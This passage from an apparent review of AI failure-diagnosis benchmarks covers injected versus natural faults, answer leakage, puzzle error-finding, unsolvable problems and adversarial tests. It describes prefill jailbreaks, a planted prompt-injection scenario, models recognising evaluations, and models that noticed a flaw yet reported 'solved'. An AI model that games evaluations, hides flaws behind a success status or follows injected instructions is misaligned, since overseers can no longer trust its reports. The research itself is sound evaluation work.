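| Classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internal activations | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier tie overall only because the classifier's lead on injected failures cancels its deficit on natural ones. The top rank depends on the mix too. The activation classifier leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 13.9 points on injected failures and trails it by 23.6 on natural ones. If w is the share of injected failures, its overall lead is

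13.9w − 23.6(1 − w)

which is zero when w is 63%. The actual share is 66.3%, so the classifier comes out just ahead. With a margin of error of 38% to 92% on the crossing point, the test cannot say which method is better overall. For a developer who wants to catch an agent's own mistakes, the natural failures are the better guide, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is clearly ahead on those.

The subject of the tasks may explain part of the gap, since every coding failure in the test is injected. A separate experiment used 468 failures from agentic tasks only. On injected failures, a classifier given the words of a step scored 64%, while one given little more than the step's role, position and length scored 45%. On natural failures, the classifier given the words had no advantage (58% against 63%). So the injected failures had recognisable wording even within one kind of task.

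On Aegis, how GPT-4.1 compares with a program that blames every agent depends on the metric. Over all 600 conversations, the program gets a micro-F1 of 49.2% and GPT-4.1 gets 50.0%. Micro-F1 adds up the correct and incorrect accusations over the whole benchmark, so finding most of the guilty agents can make up for accusing many innocent ones. If an answer counts only when it names exactly the right agents, the program gets 1.5% and GPT-4.1 gets 20.7%. On macro-F1, another common version of the score, the program beats GPT-4.1 by 18.1% to 15.3%.

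### What an auditor can know before, during and after a run

A low score may mean that the method is weak, or that the record it received did not contain the answer. To separate these explanations, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 72 methods at three points. Before a run, a method receives only the agent's task or role and the tools the agent may use, and must determine whether the agent has more access than it needs. During the run, the method must predict failure or detect a fault as it happens. Afterwards, it must identify whether the run failed, where, and from what kind of fault. In the revenue example, a method could not predict the out-of-date report before the run, but it could detect that a research agent had permission to make payments.

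On 126 of the original Who&When runs, GPT-5.5 named the decisive step 45% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% over repeated attempts, while random guessing scored 12%.

Zhao and colleagues also found cues in their own data. The pre-run test uses 1,187 configurations from six sources. In one source, the tool the agent needs always comes first in the list. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest found all 510 unnecessary tools there without a false alarm. Shuffling the lists would have removed this cue.

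Run length was a less obvious surface cue. On SWE-Gym, a set of coding runs, adding information about how steps depend on one another seemed to improve failure detection, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.147. That comparison allowed only for a straight-line relation between length and failure, and the gain disappeared (−0.005) when a curved relation was allowed. Failed runs in SWE-Gym were shorter than successful ones, the reverse of the pattern Naagarajan and Streif described, so testers should measure the effect of length in their own data.

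The labels can also favour the models that created them. For three of the six sources, two models did the labelling, and a tool was labelled unnecessary only if both flagged it. Each of these models is therefore guaranteed to find every tool labelled unnecessary. Their F1 scores were 0.82 and 0.96, against 0.70 for a model not involved in the labelling. A fair comparison has to leave out the models that made the labels.

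### Five conditions for an injected fault

CatchBench also includes injected faults. Zhao and colleagues set five conditions that these faults must meet before a score on them counts as evidence, and applied the conditions to two versions of their own data.

| Condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The fault matches a documented kind of failure | Met | Undetermined |
| No simple program can find it from traces left by the injection | Failed | Undetermined |
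| Runs with and without the fault are otherwise alike | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| The label does not depend on any detection method | Met | Met |
| People have confirmed a sample as real faults, and the data records reliably which step used which information | Not met | Not met |

In the first version, a faulty step either uses an outdated version of a file or loses the link to the information it needs. In the unaltered data, every step that touches a file links back to the most recent earlier step that touched the same file. Both faults break this pattern, and a program that checked only for such breaks found all 188 planted faults and flagged none of the 188 matching clean runs.

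For the second version, the researchers changed a value in a tool call and then recomputed the links from the altered record, which removed that giveaway. Six programs designed to find other traces of editing did no better than chance, within the margin the researchers had set. This result is reassuring only if the programs would have detected such traces had there been any. When the researchers planted known giveaways, they could show that only three of the six programs would do so, and they left the condition undetermined. The outdated-value fault was also too rare to use, with 16 suitable places in 6 of the 660 runs.

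They kept both sets of data in the release but do not treat the scores as evidence. Few benchmark builders publish such a result about their own work, and there is little reason to think other injected datasets would do much better without similar checks.

### Whether the evidence was there to find

A fault with no surface cues is still an unfair test if nothing available to the system could reveal it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) examines what testers may conclude when an agent acts on false information from a tool. Testers can say the agent ignored evidence only if they show that the evidence reached it in time.

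Let T_E be the step by which the agent has seen enough to contradict the false information, and T_S the step at which it first uses the affected fact. He and colleagues accept a fault only if some permitted sequence of actions gives

T_E < T_S

The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same item and the same request, and not contain the injected change. Together with what the agent knows, it must also be enough to show that the reply is false. For example, an agent cannot use a shop's list of product options to detect a wrong option in an order until it knows which product the order refers to.

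An agent may not look at evidence that is available to it. In one test, an airline tool falsely reported that it had changed a flight, and the agent could discover this by opening the reservation. The agents ran on two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those runs they had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the report, in 27 they saw it only afterwards, and in 57 they never looked. "Ignored the evidence" is therefore a possible diagnosis for only 17 runs, because in the other 84 the agents failed to check in time. The two problems need different labels because a developer would fix them differently.

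The interface affects which failure occurs. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which agents relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

A language-model judge that was given a description of the fault wrongly said that the agent had relied on it in 16 of 20 runs where the fault was present, but in only 5 of 32 clean runs. The judge seems to have reacted to the presence of a fault rather than to what the agent did with it. Using only fault-free controls would hide this error, which is another reason to keep runs where the agent copes with the fault.

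### Answers the system has seen before

A system may also know the answer from its training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base for 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first place to last. This correction may be too harsh, since the model could have solved some of those items anyway.

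Finished models show signs of the same problem. In 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks also reduced K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%, although some of the altered tasks may be harder.

An agent with web access can find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between search results that reveal the benchmark's name, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain the answer. In one older medical benchmark, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. Its accuracy exceeded 95% on questions whose answers it had found. The paper recommends isolated test environments,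 complete search logs and private or newly generated questions.

Failure benchmarks run the same risk, although these studies did not test failure diagnosis. Anyone can download the Who&When labels along with the traces. One check is to give the system the task without the trace and ask for the faulty step. If it is right more often than the best position rule, it may have memorised the label, or the task may contain a cue. Another check adapts the method of *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), which compares the effects of supplying a correct answer and a matching incorrect one. If the system accepts a wrong step as readily as the right one, it is copying the supplied answer instead of diagnosing the failure.

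### Systems that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs and asked 12 models which ones came from evaluations. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because they asked the models directly, Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

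The evidence is less clear on how much recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognising a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Testers should therefore measure changes in behaviour rather than infer them from recognition.

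The wording of a request can reveal that a failure occurred, as in "Which step caused the failure?" A model may also notice that a planted mistake is unlike its own output. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by asking eight models whether somebody inserted text into their earlier turns, and testers could ask the same question after a failure scenario. If a system can identify planted text, its detection score may overstate how well it would notice its own mistakes.

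### A checklist for the revenue cases

| Check | What to do with the revenue cases |
|---|---|
| Can a simple program find the answer? | Try "always step 3" and a one-step word classifier. Vary the place of the fault, and give old and new reports the same format. |
| Does the judge follow a cue? | Add harmless steps before the search so that the old report arrives at step 5. The judge's answer should move with the report. |
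| What does the judge find when the program fails? | Count the errors that only the judge finds and those that only the program finds. |
| Does the ranking depend on the mix or metric? | Score swapped reports separately from old reports that the search tool returned by itself. Penalise answers that blame every component. |
| Would the checks notice a flaw? | Put an odd header on some swapped reports and confirm that the classifier finds it. |
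| Could the evidence expose the fault? | Make sure that the report shows its year and that a second search can return the 2025 report. |
| Does the system remember the answer? | Ask for the faulty step without showing the trace. Use unpublished cases and block websites that host the benchmark. |
| Does the request reveal the test? | Ask for an ordinary review. Include correct runs, and runs where the agent noticed the old report and searched again. |

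## Testing with logical puzzles and reasoning errors

Experts often disagree about where an agent's failure began, but people rarely disagree about where a puzzle solution first goes wrong. A puzzle states its rules and contains everything needed to solve it, so anyone can check a step against the rules and the steps before it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked people with no special expertise to mark the first mistake in a model's solutions to four kinds of puzzle. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, compared with 0.64 among Chen and colleagues' experts when they identified faulty steps in agent traces.

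Testers still have to check the puzzles themselves. *SymStep* (2026), which uses logic grid puzzles, found that two puzzles in its collection each had two valid solutions. A model that reached the unrecorded solution would have seemed to fail.

### A worked example

Ana, Ben and Cal start with a red, a blue and a green ball, in that order. They make three swaps, and the question is which ball Ana holds at the end. A model writes this solution:

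| Step | Swap | What the model writes | Correct positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben | Ana blue, Ben red, Cal green | The same |
| 2 (first mistake) | Ben and Cal | Ana blue, Ben green, Cal green | Ana blue, Ben green, Cal red |
| 3 | Ana and Cal | Ana green, Ben green, Cal blue | Ana red, Ben green, Cal blue |

The model answers "green", but the correct answer is "red". A correct diagnosis would be: "At step 2, Ben took Cal's green ball, but the model did not give Cal the red one in return, so at step 3 it gave Ana the wrong ball."

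"Step 3 is wrong, because Ana should have the red ball" would be a wrong diagnosis. Ana first has the wrong ball after step 3, but that step correctly swaps the balls from where step 2 left them. The answer "Step 2 swapped the wrong two people" identifies the right step but gives the wrong reason, so it would pass a test of locating the error but fail a test of diagnosing it.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the same problem in arithmetic, mathematical and medical reasoning, where the first visible inconsistency may appear after the mistake that caused it. Clear rules help people agree on the right answer, but a system still has to trace how each step depends on earlier ones.

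### BIG-Bench Mistake

Tyen and colleagues released their labelled solutions as BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2. The five tasks are sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, working out an order from clues (logical deduction), multi-step arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets in the right order (Dyck languages).

For every task except the bracket task, the researchers chose 255 traces with wrong answers and 45 with right answers. At least three people read each trace from the start and stopped at the first wrong step, and the majority decided the label. Because they stopped there, they didn't have to decide whether a valid deduction from an earlier mistake is also a mistake. A program labelled most of the bracket traces.

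The label marks the first invalid step, which is not always the one that determines the final answer. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 traces contain a mistake but only 255 have a wrong answer, so at least 39 reached the right answer despite a mistake.

The models of the time did badly. GPT-4 scored highest overall, naming the exact step where the mistake occurred, or correctly reporting that there was none, in 52.9% of traces. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.7% on its own traces. Asking for a verdict on every step helped GPT-4 find mistakes, but models also reported more mistakes in correct traces as the number of checks grew. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each check is another chance to report an error that isn't there.

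The researchers then tested correction separately. PaLM 2 went back to the marked step, wrote a different version of it and continued from there. For comparison, they also had it do the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
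| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, but the paper's title somewhat overstates the result in saying that models "can correct" errors. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, and on four of the five tasks a random location helped about half as much as the true one. The method was very simple, though, since PaLM 2 received no hint about what was wrong with the step.

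Later work on other older or small models also found correction difficult. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. A wrong location can make models correct fewer errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without a hint and only 15.5% when given its own guess about where the error was.

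### The same test on reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests several of them on BIG-Bench Mistake. The figures are the percentage of traces in which each model correctly located the first mistake.

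| Model | Shuffled objects | Arithmetic | Logical deduction | Brackets | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (not a reasoning model) | 62.3 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 17.1 | 35.0 |
| o3 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.0 | 90.7 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 86.8 | 78.3 | 25.0 | 35.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 83.8 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 38.1 | 50.8 |
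| Qwen3-30B Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 82.9 | 76.0 | 57.2 | 15.2 | 2.8 |

OpenAI's o3 averages 84% across the tasks, compared with 40% for GPT-4. GPT-4's average rises to 53% with its best method, checking one step at a time. Models newer than o3 would probably do better, and scores on the arithmetic and shuffled-object tasks are already so high that these tasks can barely distinguish good models.

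Reasoning training can't explain all of the improvement. The two versions of Qwen3-30B score almost the same on arithmetic and shuffled objects, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, does worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting. The dataset has also been public since 2023, so the labels may have been in some of these models' training data.

### Disturbing a model's own reasoning

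Reading a finished trace is different from noticing a mistake while reasoning. To test the second ability, von Recum and colleagues took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight models, changed each one partway through, and let the same model continue. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved, and intervened at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. There were seven interventions:

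| Kind | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Added a step by another model |
| Harmless | Reworded all the reasoning so far |
| Noise | Filled a step with random characters |
| Noise | Replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | Added a wrong reasoning step |
| Misleading | Inserted a false mathematical fact |
| Misleading | Replaced a step with the start of reasoning about another topic |

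Each model continued each altered chain eight times, and the main score counted the chains where at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early interventions did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between.

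Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, that's not quite right". Such sentences made up about 15% of undisturbed reasoning and became more common right after most interventions. Rewording made them less common. It removed the hesitant phrases from the earlier reasoning, and the models continued in the same confident style. Accuracy also fell more consistently than under any other intervention. Adding "Wait" after an early switch to another topic raised recovery on the logic problems by 20.5 percentage points, but adding it after a wrong step raised recovery by less than one point.

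Recovery also took extra work. A stray Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer, while a wrong step added 16%.

These scores measure whether a model reaches the right answer, which it can do without noticing the planted error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measures the two separately in a similar experiment. Models corrected the planted error in 26.9% of continuations, were misled by it in 27.8%, and reached the right answer without correcting it in the other 45.3%. A benchmark that counted only right answers would therefore have given the models a score of 72%.

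The problems were also ones that the models could already solve. When a problem is too hard for a model, long reasoning may entrench a mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 293 failed attempts at interactive visual puzzles by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. A wrong belief typically formed in the first steps and lasted to the end. Even when a model worked out the correct solution, it usually went back to its first idea. Because the study selected failures, its results can't be used to estimate how often these models correct themselves.

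### Why practice on planted errors did not carry over

Models that struggle to catch their own mistakes could be trained on examples of mistakes and corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, which had to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudokus.

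In the training data, 80% of the solutions were correct. The other 20% each contained one to four planted errors. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step followed each planted error. The training rewarded the models for predicting the admission and the correction, but not the error. A second copy of each model trained only on correct solutions.

The error training improved multiplication by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku it added roughly ten points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

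To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the error-trained models continue them. Some of the errors came from the injector. The others were natural mistakes made by the copies trained on correct solutions, and the researchers used these in place of the error-trained models' own mistakes.

| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised natural errors |
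|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the best case, Qwen recognised 78% of the natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the uncorrected cases, it repeated the wrong step, sometimes right after writing that there was a mistake.

The planted errors were realistic. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, the researchers drew 10,000 samples from the injector, and the exact error appeared at least once in more than 95% of cases. The gap also appeared in Sudoku, where a move is easy to check, so it was not only because checking multiplication is about as hard as doing it.

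The researchers blame the context in which the errors occur. An injector picks steps at random, so it mostly spoils ones that the model would have got right, and the altered step then conflicts with what the model would have predicted. A natural error occurs where the model finds the wrong step most likely, so there may be no conflict to notice. This explanation fits the repeated mistakes well, though the experiment doesn't test it directly and larger models may behave differently. It gives testers a reason to include natural errors even in puzzles, where errors are easy to plant.

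### Finding the bug in a nearly correct program

Programs also allow objective checks, because a tester can run them. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects 173 faulty programs that language models wrote for 76 programming problems. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests.

A model first judges whether the program is correct. If it decides the program is faulty, it writes a test, made up of an input and the correct output, to expose the bug. The test counts only if the faulty program fails it and a correct program passes. In a separate task, the model is told there is a bug and must repair the program so that it passes every official test. It does this with no test, with a test it writes first, or with a test from the earlier task, which may be bad.

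| Result | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the program faulty | 71.4% | 82.7% | 85.0% | 75.1% | 54.9% |
| Judges it faulty and exposes the bug | 49.9% | 75.1% | 63.6% | 59.0% | 17.9% |
| Exposes the bug when told there is one | 61.3% | 79.8% | 72.3% | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| Repairs it without a test | 47.6% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 70.5% | 24.0% |
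| Repairs it after writing its own test | 41.6% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 23.5% |
| Repairs it with a supplied test | 45.9% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 71.0% | 28.5% |

The averages cover twelve models for the first three rows and eleven for the repairs. Every program in the judging task is faulty, so there are no correct programs for comparison. The second row is better evidence, because a model can't expose a bug by guessing that one exists.

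The main difficulty was finding an input that would trigger the bug. Models that knew about the bug wrote a valid input 86.4% of the time, but only 63.8% of their inputs made the faulty program go wrong. When an input did trigger the bug, the models nearly always gave the correct output for it.

On average, tests did not help models repair programs, partly because many tests failed to expose the bug. Bansal and colleagues also compared only the cases where both the model's own test and the supplied one exposed the bug. In those cases, models repaired 64.2% of programs with their own test, 57.8% with the supplied test and 63.9% with none, so even a working test of their own gave them almost no advantage over having no test. The difference between using their own tests and supplied ones varied widely between models. According to Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, a web summary of the study, GPT-5.2 Codex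 did 16.9 points better with its own tests than with supplied ones, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did 28.1 points worse.

A successful repair is also weak evidence that the model diagnosed the fault. Gemini 3 Flash repaired more programs than it exposed bugs in, and it could write a correct solution from scratch for 78.9% of the problems. It may therefore have replaced some faulty programs without working out what was wrong with them.

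### Puzzles with no solution

Sometimes the question itself is flawed, and the right response is to say so. Puzzles suit this test too, because a program can prove that a puzzle has no solution. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 441 unsolvable problems and 458 solvable ones. The puzzles include mazes with a blocked route and sets of numbers that cannot make 24. For competition mathematics, where no such proof was practical, a language model added contradictions to real problems, and people checked the final test set.

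Gemini 3 recognised between 90% and 100% of the unsolvable puzzles of each kind, but only 21.2% of the contradictory mathematics problems. It solved 95% of the mathematics problems without contradictions, so a lack of mathematical skill is unlikely to explain the low rate. A model can discover that a maze has no route by searching for one, but it may miss a contradiction in a mathematics problem if it follows a familiar method that doesn't use the conflicting condition.

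Solvable problems serve as the clean controls here. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, use pairs of logical formulas that differ by one small edit. In one formula, some choice of true and false values meets all the conditions, and in the other no choice does. Their score is

ADR = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

A model that always answers "solvable" is right half the time but has an ADR of 0, while random guessing would score about 0.25. Most models without reasoning training fell below 0.2 once the formulas had 25 variables, because they called nearly every formula solvable. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables but only 0.35 at 50, where most of its attempts ran out of time.

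The newest models can be very good at spotting impossible problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, with one impossible version in each pair. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that solved more valid problems weren't always better at rejecting impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems.

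Some models noticed the flaw in a problem and still reported success. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but 11 solved a corrected version and gave the status "solved". In one problem, the left end of a beam must lift off its support, but the text includes a gauge reading that shows downward movement. Fable 5.1 pointed out the conflict, ignored the reading and marked the problem solved. Software that reads only the status would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the text.

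The reply format had a large effect. When Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to 30 and Opus 4.8's from 9 to 30. But Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the valid partners, 19 instead of 24. Results also varied between runs with the original format, where Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems in earlier runs before rejecting 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or its results normally varied that much, so a single run is a poor basis for ranking models on this ability.

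### From puzzles to open-ended work

A model that can't find a mistake when the rules and all the evidence are on the page will probably struggle with a long agent trace. A high puzzle score is much less informative. o3 averaged 84% on BIG-Bench Mistake, but it was also one of the four judges that rarely found the decisive step in Shen and colleagues' failed software repairs. Part of the difference is in the labels, since BIG-Bench Mistake asks only for the first invalid step. The software failures were also harder to see, because an agent that searches the wrong file doesn't break any rule.

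Skill seems to carry over between puzzles with the same logical structure. Zhang and colleagues rewrote their formulas as problems about graphs and about packing boxes, and most models gave the same answer before and after the rewriting for more than 80% of them. However, that figure includes matching wrong answers, and a model that called every problem solvable would score 100%.

Mistakes in open-ended work may also occur at different steps than they do in the puzzles. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of scientific research runs by AI agents, 68.1% of the runs with errors first went wrong at the first tool call. A program that always named that step would score 68.1% at locating the first error, well above GPT-4's score on the puzzles. The software running the agents may partly explain this pattern.

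Contradictions, which make up most of the impossible problems above, are also easier to spot than gaps. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5 handled conflicting instructions far better than missing information, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the tools it needed were unavailable. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tested six ways of making a problem incomplete or inconsistent, and no model did well on all six. Several did better when a number was deleted than when a qualifier was changed. In the revenue example, the old report at step 3 contradicts the question, while the missing year at step 4 is a gap.

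## Testing with adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system act against the wishes of its developers or users. Security tests usually measure whether the attack worked. A failure-analysis benchmark also has to measure whether the system recognised the attack.

Suppose that, in the revenue example, the search tool returns a web page with a planted instruction to report a false figure. Four outcomes are possible:

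| | The agent recognises the attack | The agent does not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **The attack fails** | It gives the right figure and warns the user about the page | It gives the right figure and never mentions the instruction |
| **The attack succeeds** | It gives the false figure, but afterwards identifies the page as the cause | It gives the false figure and stands by it |

An attack success rate compares the two rows and contains no information about the columns.

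### Asking a model about a reply it was forced to start

Chat models normally refuse harmful requests. In a prefill attack, the attacker tries to get around this by writing the opening of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested whether models recognise such a reply afterwards. They gave 1,085 harmful requests to ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each request once normally and once with a prefilled opening. The researchers then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

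A small classifier sorted the answers into those that claimed the reply as intended and those that disowned it. The main results cover only requests where the forced opening changed a safety filter's verdict on the reply. The recognition gap is

gap = P(model claims the reply | normal) − P(model claims the reply | compromised)

Qwen3-14B had 456 such requests. It identified 86.8% of its normal replies and 12.7% of its compromised replies as its own, a gap of 74.1 points. This gap equals the hit rate (the 87.3% of compromised replies it disowned) minus the false-alarm rate (the 13.2% of normal replies it disowned).

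| Model | Normal replies claimed | Compromised replies claimed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap of the ten models, but it still claimed one in eight compromised replies, compared with an average of 25.3% across all ten. Qwen3-4B claimed the fewest compromised replies, but only because it disowned nearly every reply, so a low claim rate alone does not show that a model can detect compromised replies.

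The gap also depends on which requests are included. Over all 1,085 requests, it shrinks to 41.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.1 points for Qwen3-32B. Part of this drop is reasonable, because a model that refuses despite the forced opening can fairly claim the refusal as its own.

### Recognising harm or recognising interference

A model's normal reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal, while the compromised reply is often harmful. A model could therefore get a large gap by disowning anything harmful, even if it had no sign that somebody else had written the opening.

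Nguyen and colleagues checked this with harmless openings of the same length on unrelated topics. Qwen3-14B claimed 84.1% of these replies, almost exactly its rate for normal ones, so its gap disappeared. It had apparently been reacting to harmful content, not the interference. The two larger Gemma models behaved differently. Gemma-3-27B's gap rose from 13.1 points with harmful openings to 34.2 with harmless ones. It may have detected the insertion, but any reader would think an opening about photosynthesis was an accident if the request was about something else.

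When the researchers instead asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models said no nearly every time, whether or not the opening was forced. Qwen3-14B would usually say that it had not meant a compromised reply, which is a useful warning, but would also wrongly deny that anyone had interfered with it. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did somewhat better on the tampering question, with gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points.

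The models' internal activity also suggests that the signal comes from refusal. Earlier research found a direction in that activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and removing it suppresses refusals. Nguyen and colleagues removed it from six models, and the recognition gap fell to within six points of zero in all of them. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in several models, and in Qwen3-14B it did so about as much as removing the refusal direction. The evidence that refusal plays a special role is therefore much stronger for some models than for others.

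Training models to give the right answer about their replies had mixed effects. The researchers tried three training methods on nine of the models and tested the trained models on 584 requests from a benchmark not used in training. The gap widened in all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, mostly because they claimed more of their normal replies. Training did not improve answers to the tampering question, and Llama-3.1-8B's gap on that question fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3.

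The training also made most of the models easier to attack. With one method, the success rate of forced openings on Gemma-3-27B rose by 28.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because the same weights produce both the later answer and the original continuation, so training one changes the other. A benchmark that measured only recognition would have shown an improvement.

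### Altered history in harmless conversations

Using harmless text avoids confusing a model's reaction to harm with its detection of interference. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* uses everyday choices, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, the researchers kept only questions that it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text presented as the model's own, usually arguing for the option it had not chosen, and later asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

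Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on whether they were in its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. It raised no false alarms on untouched conversations. Several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the insertion but still followed it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual choice without flagging anything in 12%. When they inserted a whole earlier turn, the figures were 4% and 28%. Detection and resistance also seemed to depend on different features of the text. Rewriting an insertion in another model's style made Opus 4.5 much more likely to detect it, while the opinion in the text mainly affected whether the model followed it.

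Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. For inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy rose from 72% to 96% when it could think before answering. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on altered and untouched conversations, and chance is 50%. Opus 4.5 was less accurate when the question didn't explain the attack.

Some of this ability came from surface cues. The researchers could not write into the Claude models' hidden reasoning, so they put a visible reasoning block in the reply instead. When Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning and explained how it could tell, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time. In a test on recorded agent runs, Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in some messages. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly every coding run it saw, including most of its own successful ones.

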